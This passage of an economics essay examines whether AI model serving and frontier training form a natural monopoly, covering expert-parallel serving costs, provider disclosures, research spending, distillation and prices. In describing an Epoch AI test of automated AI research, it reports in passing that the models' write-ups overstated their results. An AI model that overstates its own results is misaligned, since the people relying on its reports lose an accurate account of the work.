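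If the router used every expert equally often, the expected number of experts to read in each layer would be 256 × (1 − (31/32)^b), as Mazurek and Schreiber show. For a few batch sizes, this gives:

| Batch size | Experts read per layer | Experts read per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 252 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 |

With 32 users, reading per user has fallen by only 36%, compared with 97% in a dense model. Routers pick some experts more often than others, so small batches are a little more efficient in practice. A batch of 32 ran faster on Mazurek and Schreiber's own machines than their model predicted.

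At large batches, the GPU reads every expert's weights, but each expert in DeepSeek-R1 handles only 8 of every 256 tokens, or one thirty-second of the batch. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calls this 32-fold dilution the "MoE tax". The paper assumes 4-bit weights, which halve the bytes to read and so halve the break-even batch to about 148 users for a dense model on an H100. Multiplying by 32 gives about 4,700 users for DeepSeek-R1.

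A small installation doesn't have enough memory for that many conversations. DeepSeek's compressed cache takes only 70 kilobytes per token, but Mazurek and Schreiber calculate that 32 H100s can hold at most about 279 conversations of 32,768 tokens. At DeepSeek's reported average length of 4,989 tokens, the same memory would hold about 1,800.

### Spreading the experts across a cluster

Providers get around this with expert parallelism, which divides the experts among many GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Each GPU reads only its own few experts and uses them for tokens from every conversation in the cluster.

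The best-documented example is LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). It describes using SGLang, a free program for serving models, to run DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, on 12 nodes of eight H100s each. A node is a single server, and its GPUs have much faster connections to each other than to other servers. LMSYS used separate nodes for prefill and decoding so that long prompts would not interrupt answers already in progress.

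In the decoding test, 72 GPUs each handled 256 conversations, or about 18,400 in total. Pooling the whole cluster's traffic gave each expert an average of 576 tokens at every step, compared with the eight it would get from 256 conversations alone. Each node generated 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as when the model ran on separate pairs of nodes without expert parallelism. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $0.20 per million output tokens.

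That figure covers only decoding, because the SGLang team measured each phase as if the other had unlimited resources. Reading prompts would add about $0.085 per million input tokens at the team's prefill speed of 52,300 tokens a second per node. Users waited two to five seconds for an answer to begin and then received about ten tokens a second, which is slow for a coding assistant. Some of the 5.2-fold gain came from better software, so it overstates the effect of scale.

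Adding GPUs to a cluster helps less as the cluster grows. DeepSeek's experts take up about 661 gigabytes, which can be split across the GPUs, but every GPU needs its own copy of another 11 gigabytes or so of weights. Each GPU therefore holds about 32 gigabytes of weights in a cluster of 32, about 22 in a cluster of 64, and about 17 in a cluster of 128. Doubling the cluster from 32 to 64 frees 10 gigabytes per GPU for conversations, while doubling it again frees only five.

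Some overheads grow with the size of the cluster. More of the data has to travel over the slower connections between servers. The work also becomes harder to balance, because a few experts are used much more than the rest and the whole cluster has to wait for the busiest GPU. The SGLang team responded by storing 32 extra copies of experts on the cluster, and the balancing system as a whole increased decoding output by a factor of about 2.5.

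### What providers have reported

DeepSeek published figures for its whole serving operation over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, it used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the computing cost $87,072. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that revenue would have been $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged its R1 prices for every token. The profit would then have been 545% of the computing cost.

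DeepSeek actually earned much less, because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. The cost figure also leaves out training and staff. The disclosure is more useful as evidence of what serving costs at full scale, with real users and uneven demand. DeepSeek reported 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for the day, so it spent about $0.52 on computing for every million output tokens, including the cost of reading the prompts.

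DeepSeek decoded tokens on groups of 18 nodes, and each group held a complete set of experts. The company's fleet was large enough for several groups, so a competitor with a fraction of DeepSeek's traffic could have filled one and decoded tokens at a similar cost.

Yuan and Long make the advantage of scale look far larger. They calculate that DeepSeek-R1 costs $21 per million output tokens on a single eight-GPU node and $0.26 on a 96-GPU cluster, a factor of about 80. The node costs $21 an hour and serves 16 users at about 17 tokens a second each, so it generates just under a million tokens an hour. The cluster costs $252 an hour and generates 963 million tokens in that time.

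The comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because the two results come from different tests with different software. Users of the node also receive text noticeably faster than users of the SGLang cluster, the source of Yuan and Long's cluster figure. They calculate that the node could serve about 100 users at six tokens a second for $9.41 per million tokens, which would reduce the gap to about 36 times, but they consider that speed too slow to sell. They also assume that all 96 of the cluster's GPUs were decoding, while the SGLang team measured decoding on 72.

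Yuan and Long's paper also promotes the Skymizer HTX-301, a chip with less computing power and more memory, as a better choice for small operators, so a high cost for a small GPU installation helps their argument. They estimate that a $28,000 Skymizer server could run DeepSeek-R1 for two users at about $12 per million tokens, and that adding servers would not change that cost. By their figures, the chip would remove the economies of scale but still cost about 46 times as much per token as a full GPU cluster.

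The SGLang team's 5.2-fold gain is a better guide because both measurements used the same model and the same kind of GPU. It suggests that a provider with only enough traffic for two nodes would pay about $1 per million output tokens, while one that could fill the cluster would pay $0.20. That difference would still make it hard for the smaller provider to compete on price.

### How much of the market one cluster needs

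Whether this makes serving a natural monopoly depends on how the output of an efficient cluster compares with demand. At Yuan and Long's figure of 2,787 output tokens a second per GPU, 96 GPUs generate about 268,000 tokens a second, or 0.69 trillion over a 30-day month.

A working cluster would generate less, because some of its GPUs have to process prompts and demand is sometimes low. DeepSeek's whole fleet averaged about 1,070 output tokens a second per GPU. At that rate, 96 GPUs would generate 0.27 trillion tokens a month. The higher figure is more cautious here because it means a provider needs more customers to fill its cluster.

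Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), or about 1,380 trillion a month. Google does not report input and output tokens separately, so a fair comparison has to assume a split. Output made up 22% of DeepSeek's tokens on the day it disclosed. The share may be much lower at Google, because coding agents repeatedly send long files and conversations back to the model, so the table also includes an output share of 5%. Another column shows a cluster ten times larger, in case Google's models need far more hardware than DeepSeek's.

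| Assumed output share | Google's API output per month | One 96-GPU cluster as a share of it | A cluster ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 304 trillion | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 69 trillion | 1% | 10% |

The API traffic of one large provider could alone fill between 100 and 440 efficient clusters, so minimum efficient scale in serving is probably between 0.2% and 1% of that traffic. Even if an efficient cluster had to be ten times larger, the traffic could fill at least ten of them.

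The whole market is much bigger. In May 2026, Google's products together were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). API traffic was then 19 billion tokens a minute, equivalent to about a quarter of that. Demand has also grown quickly. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put API traffic at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The October figure was roughly double the one from the spring, so the share of demand needed to fill a cluster of a given size halved.

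Serving costs may still be technically subadditive, meaning that one company could serve the whole market for less than two could. Two companies might each have a partly filled cluster, while a single company would have only one partly filled cluster. But if the market needs 100 clusters, the waste is at most about 1% of the total. Narechania was right that costs fall with scale, but serving costs stop falling appreciably at a size that many companies can reach.

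An efficient cluster is also affordable. Renting 96 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $138,000 a month. Yuan and Long estimate that buying a cluster of 96 to 320 GPUs would cost between $4 million and $13 million, and they conclude that only operators with enormous demand can keep one busy. The demand required is enormous for a hospital or a small company running a model for its own staff, but modest for a business that sells to the public.

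But the calculation applies to each model separately, so a provider that hosts 20 large models has to attract enough users to each of them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models and providers, handled about 250 trillion tokens a month in 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. If 22% of those tokens were output, a model would need about 1.3% of OpenRouter's traffic to fill one cluster. If only 5% were output, the model would need about 5.5% of the traffic. Serving a less popular model may well cost less with one host than with two. That host would have little power over prices as long as its customers could switch to a similar model.

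### Newer software and rack-scale systems

Small providers already use these methods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the InferenceX serving benchmark, reported in 2026 that wide expert parallelism was in production at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and in use at Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, much smaller companies that mainly host models for others. These smaller companies would have had little reason to build such clusters if only the largest developers could fill them.

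Much of the software is free. vLLM, a program anyone can download, includes expert parallelism, load balancing and separate prefill. In December 2025, the vLLM team reported about 2,200 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek models on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, up from about 1,500 in earlier benchmarks. A company that hosts a model can therefore benefit from much of this engineering without paying for it all itself.

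Hardware is changing the size of an efficient cluster. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack and connects them all at speeds that earlier systems offered only within a server. Each B200 GPU in the rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, compared with 50 over a typical connection between servers. This removes much of the delay that limits expert parallelism. In Mazurek and Schreiber's model, the rack can handle larger batches than the older systems while still giving every user at least 20 tokens a second.

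Providers often promise a minimum speed, which forces them to keep batches small. Mazurek and Schreiber find that this hurts small installations most, and they see it as a natural advantage for companies with hundreds of thousands of customers. A rack-scale system could reduce the number of GPUs a provider needs to keep such a promise, but each GPU also produces more, so the provider may need more customers to keep the system busy.

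The SGLang team reported 2.7 times higher decoding throughput for DeepSeek on a setup that used 48 of a rack's 72 GPUs. If every GPU generated 2.7 times as much as in the H100 test, those 48 would produce about 0.9 trillion tokens a month. That is more than the output of the 96 H100s, but only 0.3% of Google's API output if output tokens make up 22% of its traffic, or 1.4% if they make up 5%.

Faster service can instead reduce the scale a provider needs to be efficient. The InferenceX benchmark plots throughput against interactivity, the speed at which each user receives text, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treat this trade-off as central to comparing systems. In Erdil's model, serving DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens a second per user takes 54 H100s and a batch of only 247, and costs $1.10 per million tokens. This setup would generate about 74 billion tokens a month, roughly a tenth of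 the output of the 96-GPU cluster. A company that specialises in fast service would have higher costs than one that sells slow, cheap tokens, but it would need far fewer customers to reach an efficient size.

### Uneven demand, repeated text and chip prices

One advantage of a large provider that does not depend on cluster size comes from pooling demand. If requests arrive independently, the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the average. A provider with an average of 100 simultaneous requests needs about 30% spare capacity to cover all but the rarest peaks (three standard deviations). With 10,000 it needs 3%, and with a million 0.3%. A provider with enough demand to fill the SGLang team's 72-GPU system, which handles 18,400 conversations at once, needs only about 2%, so further growth saves very little.

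Demand also rises and falls together, because most people in a country work and sleep at similar times, so adding customers in the same time zone doesn't even out the load. DeepSeek dealt with this by using all its nodes for serving during the day and moving some to research and training at night, according to its own account, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. A company that only hosts models cannot do this, although it can rent fewer GPUs at night if its cloud provider allows it.

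DeepSeek's figures give a rough upper limit on what this flexibility was worth. It used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. Paying for 278 nodes all day would have cost $106,752, which is 23% more than paying for the average. This is a useful advantage for a company that both trains and serves models, but several such companies can have it at once.

Providers also save money by reusing the processing of earlier text. When a user sends a follow-up question, most of the prompt is the conversation so far, and a provider that has stored the key-value cache doesn't need to process that part again. DeepSeek found 56.3% of its input tokens already in storage. It charged $0.14 per million for these and $0.55 per million for new input, so its average input price was about $0.32 per million. Mazurek and Schreiber add that providers can keep caches on ordinary disks for days, because fetching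 a long cache is often faster than recalculating it.

A larger provider may find more repeated text, for example when thousands of people use an application that starts every request with the same instructions. If that raised the share of input tokens already stored from 56% to 70%, the average input price at DeepSeek's rates would fall by about 18%. But much of the repetition occurs within one conversation or one customer's software, where the provider's size makes no difference. Caching probably does more to discourage customers from switching halfway through a task than to favor large providers, since a new provider would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

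Large companies may also pay less for chips. The lowest GPU rental prices Erdil found at one cloud provider were for customers who rented many GPUs for a long period. A 20% discount would reduce the GPU cost of every token by 20%, however large the buyer already was. The discount is an economy of scale if bulk orders are cheaper to fulfil, because concentrating demand in one buyer then saves real resources. If it only reflects the buyer's bargaining power, it moves money from the seller to the buyer and does not make a single supplier any cheaper for society. Small hosts can get some of these savings by renting from a cloud company that buys in bulk.

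Access to chips may matter more than their price. Yuan and Long report that high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that GPUs require are sold out into 2026–27, which favours companies that placed large orders early. But even those companies run short, as Google did when it described itself as "supply constrained" in July 2026. A provider that is short of supply cannot take over its competitors' customers, however low its cost per token.

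## Training, research and tooling as fixed costs

Many companies can reach the size at which serving costs stop falling, so the case for a natural monopoly in AI rests mainly on what a developer spends before it serves anyone. A second developer has to pay for its own research, training runs and software even if it wins only a few customers. A frontier developer spends far more on these than the cost of a single training run, and this spending can grow along with the market.

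### What a frontier developer spends

The final training run is only one part of the cost of a new model. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas don't work. Engineers build practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and tests that show whether the model has fixed it. The developer also pays salaries and buys data. These costs are fixed because they don't depend on how many questions customers later ask.

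The best public figures come from the *S-1*, the prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Parekh, in *AI*, first-half revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The research group Epoch AI made a similar breakdown for 2025 from press reports of Anthropic's projections. The table compares both breakdowns, in billions of dollars, with the example that Goldstein and Salib use to argue that training is cheap relative to the market.

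| | Goldstein and Salib's example | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| Serving | 5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Computing for training and research | 1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Other costs | not counted | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Training and research computing as a multiple of serving | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Training and research computing as a share of revenue | 10% | 91% | 37% |

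The last column assumes that serving took a full third of the computing bill and research took the rest. "Other costs" are the rest of total operating costs. They include research salaries, which are fixed, but also sales and customer support, which grow with the business. In the first half of 2026, about $2.3 billion of them were share-based pay and charitable contributions. If all the other costs were fixed, Anthropic's fixed costs would be 4.7 times its serving costs and 86% of revenue. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones in the table.

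Outsiders disagree about how much it costs to serve AI models. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, put Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers) at about 44% for the second quarter. But Anthropic's entire computing bill that quarter, including research, was only 48% of revenue, so the margin must have been above 52% unless supplying customers involves large costs besides computing.

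Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Growth slowed in the same quarter and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic mostly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that research became more expensive.

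OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its fixed costs appear to be even heavier. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Even if serving had cost as much as OpenAI's entire revenue, the company would have spent about another $10.9 billion on everything else.

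A developer also has to keep paying these costs. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A water company can use a pipe for decades, but a frontier developer that stopped training new models would probably lose much of its business within a year or two.

### Testing Goldstein and Salib's arithmetic

Goldstein and Salib describe a company that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving, and takes in over $10 billion. If one developer served all the company's customers, the total cost would be $6 billion. If two developers split them, each would have to train its own model, and the total would be $7 billion, 17% more. Costs in this example are therefore subadditive, and Goldstein and Salib accept that a second investment of this kind is "in some sense" a deadweight loss.

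The example does show that the market can afford duplicate training runs. Revenue of $10 billion leaves $5 billion after serving costs, enough for five runs at $1 billion each. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody could afford to compete with the leader, but it doesn't show that several developers are as cheap as one.

The example also counts only one training run and leaves out the research behind it. Using Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, a second developer that matched Anthropic's research computing and took half its customers would raise the combined computing bill by 67%, from $9 billion to $15 billion.

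The apparent waste is greater in a market with several large developers. Four companies with Anthropic's computing costs would each spend $6 billion on research and $3 billion on serving in six months, for a total of $36 billion. A single company could serve all their customers for $18 billion, with $6 billion going to research and $12 billion to serving.

That calculation overstates the waste because it treats all research as duplication. Developers try different methods and learn from each other's products and publications, so four research programmes should discover more than one would. A monopolist might also spend much less than $6 billion because it would have no competitors, which would lower the total cost but leave customers with worse models.

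Goldstein and Salib would probably reply that most research spending is an investment in the next model and shouldn't count as a cost of supplying the current one. They already attribute frontier developers' losses more to heavy investment in research and growth than to earlier models failing to pay for themselves. They could add that the market is now larger than the one in their example. Anthropic's revenue after serving costs was about $13.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice what it spent on computing for research.

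This reply works for whether a particular model earned back its cost. It works less well for the cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer whose revenue comes mostly from its newest models has to keep investing in the next one. The $13.3 billion would also have to cover salaries and other costs, and Anthropic's costs came to slightly more than that in total. Its customers paid for only about one frontier research programme of that size.

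### Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs

A larger market can normally support more firms, because each firm needs a smaller share of it to cover its fixed costs. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why this sometimes doesn't happen. Technology sets some sunk costs, called exogenous, such as the price of a plant of efficient size. Firms choose others, called endogenous, such as extra spending on advertising or research to make a product more attractive. A firm gains more from this spending when there are more customers to win.

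Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could have many more firms. In industries that advertised heavily, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few firms could keep a large share of even the biggest markets, because their advertising budgets grew with the market.

A model simpler than Sutton's shows how this works. Let M be the revenue that all developers together have left after serving costs. Each developer pays a basic entry cost of 1 and then chooses an amount e to spend on quality. Its share of M is

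share = e^a / (sum of e^a for all developers).

The exponent a measures how strongly spending attracts customers. When a is 0.5, doubling e makes a developer 1.4 times as attractive. When a is 1.5, it makes it 2.8 times as attractive. With n identical developers, an extra dollar of spending brings in aM(n − 1)/(n²e) dollars. Developers keep spending until that falls to one dollar, so each spends

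e = aM(n − 1)/n².

The table gives the largest number of developers that can cover their costs.

| Strength of the response to spending | M = 12 | M = 120 | M = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 6 | 60 | 600 |
| a = 1 | 3 | 10 | 34 |
| a = 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the market grows a hundredfold and still supports only two developers. Each spends 4.5 on quality in the smallest market and 450 in the largest. If a third developer entered, competition would push each developer's spending on quality up to M/3. Each would also take in M/3, leaving nothing to pay the entry cost.

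Sutton's account complicates both sides of the argument. Goldstein and Salib compare today's training cost with today's revenue, but if higher spending wins enough customers, developers will spend more as revenue grows. Korinek and Vipra compare how fast training costs and the market grow, treating the two as separate, but on Sutton's account market growth partly causes the growth in training costs. Costs therefore need not outgrow revenue to the point where only one developer is left, and the result may be a lasting oligopoly instead of a monopoly.

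Where AI falls in the table depends on how much spending improves a model and how much customers care about the improvement. Quality rises slowly with spending. In measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which Goldstein and Salib cite for their scaling argument, ten times as much computing lowered a model's prediction error by about 11%. But customers can respond sharply to small differences. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on its models having fallen behind in practical quality.

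How much a small difference in quality matters probably varies by task. A software company may move all its coding work to a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, because each mistake takes an engineer's time to fix. Someone who wants a summary of an email has little reason to pay for the better model. The market for frontier models could then support only a few developers, while the market for adequate ones supports dozens.

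Anthropic's spending so far fits Sutton's theory only loosely. Its spending on research computing nearly tripled, from $4.1 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of about $12 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew about sevenfold, from $4.6 billion to an annual rate of $32.6 billion. Research computing grew with the business, as the theory predicts, but fell from 91% of revenue to 37%.

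That fall may not last, because data centres take time to build and Anthropic has ordered a great deal of capacity. It had committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure as of 30 September 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue would need to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

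These contracts make it harder to separate fixed from marginal cost. Anthropic can use the same chips for research or for customers, so part of the money will pay for serving. But as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out, the company has to pay whether or not the customers come, and they can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic could try to rent out its spare capacity. It would recover less if the whole industry had spare capacity at once, and the commitments would then become largely sunk.

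### How cheaply followers can catch up

A newcomer doesn't have to match the leader's research budget if it can copy the results. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained for just over $5 million in late 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, a weaker model released in March 2023, cost about $100 million.

Better training methods explain part of the difference. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, as in the estimate Goldstein and Salib use, it falls by a factor of about six in the 21 months between the two models. That would cut GPT-4's $100 million cost to about $16 million, still three times DeepSeek's figure. At the same rate, a follower saves 65% by waiting a year but only about 40% by waiting six months, so a developer needs other savings to follow cheaply after six months.

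Competitors can lower their fixed costs by accepting slightly lower quality and doing without the leader's last, most expensive improvement. They can also avoid the leader's failed experiments. Once a released model shows that a method works, competitors know which direction is worth pursuing, even if the developer keeps the details secret.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 also omits much of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave as the cost of training R1 is even narrower, because it covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

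Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published training costs also exclude research, so the comparison is fair. They add that, now that DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can reproduce a model at V3's level for about $5 million. Both points are reasonable, but a company with $5 million has little reason to reproduce V3, since it can download the weights for free. It would need to match a much newer model to win customers from the leaders, and DeepSeek's figure is weak evidence of what that costs.

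Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter open-weight model. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on examples that R1 had generated.

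DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its distilled models. If a follower bought that many from a leading developer, at 10,000 tokens each, it would need 8 billion tokens. These would cost $400,000 at $50 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.1. The follower would still have to pay for training and a good base model, but it would avoid much of the cost of discovering how to solve the problems.

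Leading developers have strong reasons to resist distillation. They can forbid it in their contracts, close suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning from customers. A follower that relies on distillation also has to wait for the stronger model to be released. Distillation can therefore narrow a gap more easily than it can close it, and it would help far less if the leaders used their best models only internally.

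Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the frontier, while PitchBook expects leads on benchmarks to fade in six to 12 months. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Parameter count is only a rough guide to training cost, but Kimi K3's size suggests that following the frontier closely now costs far more than $5 million.

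For everyday use, such a gap may matter little. Korinek and Vipra report scores from a leaderboard on which people compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In November 2024 the top model scored 1340 and the original GPT-4 scored 1186. By the leaderboard's formula, users would still prefer the older model's answer about 29% of the time after 20 months of progress. Harder tasks, such as long programming projects, probably show a larger difference.

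Open weights also let many companies share a follower's fixed cost. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American hosts such as Fireworks serve Kimi K3. None of these companies had to train a large model from scratch. Korinek and Vipra point out that one company's use of a trained model doesn't prevent anyone else from using it, so the economically efficient price for the weights is zero. At that price, someone other than the companies using the weights has to pay for the training.

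Meta was willing to publish the weights of its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to sell a leading model. Other publishers have their own reasons, and any of them could stop. Goldstein and Salib expect fast followers to last indefinitely because of how training costs behave, but this reasoning covers only the cost of following, not the decision to publish weights. If the best followers kept their weights private, customers could still choose between suppliers, but each new supplier would have to pay to train its own model.

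### Whether AI research could lengthen a lead

Leading AI companies could pull further ahead of their followers if their models did much of the research on the next models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to do this, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic evidently expects its competitors to try the same, so even if the plan works, several companies might end up ahead together.

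In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Each model ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

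The test suggests these models could not yet replace the people who come up with new training methods. They might still speed up research a lot, because a model that writes code and runs experiments saves time even if the researchers supply the ideas. Results for particular models also go out of date quickly.

A lead could also become more valuable without getting longer. If AI research triples the pace of progress and followers stay six months behind, the gap in capability between their models and the leader's becomes three times as large. Customers who need the best model would then have a stronger reason to pay the leader's price.

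Whether the leader gets further ahead depends partly on whether its competitors can use the same AI to do research. They can rent any generally available model, including the leader's own, unless its terms forbid this use. A model the developer keeps for itself gives it a private advantage. Anthropic already sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is open only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

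If AI makes ideas about training plentiful, the largest companies could benefit most, even if every company uses the same AI researcher. Testing those ideas takes experiments, and the largest companies have the computing power to run more of them. Research spending would then win customers more effectively than before and, in Sutton's terms, move the industry towards the bottom row of the table.

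### Tools shared across products

A developer can spread its research and training costs over several products. Anthropic sells the same models to software developers by the token, to individuals by subscription, and inside coding, security and document tools. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions $6.9 billion. If Anthropic had sold only subscriptions, nine months of revenue would barely have covered six months of research computing. This economy of scope puts a company that wants to train a frontier model for a single use at a disadvantage.

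Tools that make serving cheaper have a similar effect. If a tool costs T a year and reduces serving costs by a fraction s, it pays for itself once the yearly serving bill exceeds T/s. The invented figures below show how the required scale can vary.

| Tool | Yearly cost | Reduction in serving costs | Serving bill at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | $10 million | 20% | $50 million |
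| Custom chip | $500 million | 20% | $2.5 billion |
| Less successful custom chip | $500 million | 5% | $10 billion |

At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend up to $6 billion a year on serving, which would justify the first chip but not the second. Anthropic has a 15-person chip design team, so it seems to be taking the idea of making its own chip seriously. A host that spends $50 million a year could not justify its own chip.

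But a company can benefit from a chip it didn't design. Google designs AI chips called TPUs for its own data centres, and it spreads their cost over other companies' demand as well. Anthropic, a direct competitor, has agreed to about $161 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through the chip company Broadcom. Google may keep some of the savings, but the arrangement shows that a tool with a very high fixed cost doesn't have to leave the industry with only one model provider.

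Free serving software such as vLLM and SGLang reduces the advantage further. The speed-up that the vLLM team reported in December 2025 would cut the computing cost of each token by nearly a third. Small hosts get the same percentage saving as large ones if they have enough skill and traffic to run the software well. Large developers can still add private improvements, but these have to outperform the free software, which keeps improving.

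Agent software, which lets a model read files, run programs and use other services, is also a fixed cost. Connecting a model to thousands of business applications is expensive if every AI developer has to build its own connections. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives applications a common way to offer their tools and data to AI systems. An application company can build one connection that works with several models, which spares each AI developer part of the fixed cost.

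Unlike these tools, evaluation and compliance systems may not reduce serving costs at all. If testing models, keeping records and reporting to regulators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $68 billion a year, as Anthropic would at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for one earning $100 million. A rule that seems cheap to a frontier developer could therefore keep a small one out of the market. Shared tools would help with these costs too. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for checking that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights, though Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

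### User data

User data is the remaining possible source of a lasting advantage. Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made it much less important, since engineers can build practice environments without customers. The industry's history gives their argument some support. In 2017 Google had money, computing power, enormous amounts of data from Search and YouTube, and the new transformer architecture that today's language models use, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it for a time.

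Their argument has a weak point, though, because customers' work can supply material for practice environments. When a coding agent tries to fix a bug, the project's tests show whether it succeeded. A developer allowed to learn from millions of these attempts can see which tasks its model fails at and build exercises around them. These results are more useful than a record of which chatbot answer someone liked, and the company with the most agent customers would collect the most of them.

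The size of that advantage depends on how quickly additional examples stop helping. The first thousand failures with a common programming language may reveal most of what is wrong, in which case a provider with a tenth of the leader's customers would learn nearly as much. But only a large provider may see enough examples of rare and specialised tasks. A smaller company could instead pay experts to create examples, but this would be another fixed cost, which it might not be able to afford.

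Customers can also withhold their data. Businesses have good reason to keep their code and documents out of a supplier's next model, and some hosts compete on data privacy. Fireworks, for example, offers Kimi K3 with zero data retention.

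## What prices, market shares and entry show so far

If research costs make the frontier a natural monopoly, developers should start to leave the market. The largest developer should gain a growing cost advantage, because it spreads its research costs over more customers, and its profit margins should rise as competitors leave. If the market is contestable, new companies should keep entering, customers should switch to them, and prices should fall towards cost.

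Low prices and new entrants aren't enough to rule out a natural monopoly. Both also occur in a war of attrition, where each company hopes to be the last survivor. A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. If a 1% price rise always reduces the quantity it sells by 2%, its most profitable price is twice its marginal cost, so a 90% fall in that cost lowers the price by 90%. It therefore matters who is entering, what they sell and who is paying for the low prices.

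### Prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into three groups and fits trends to 60 prices for model input between June 2020 and March 2026.

| Group | Prices | Time for the price to halve | Variation that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-priced | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

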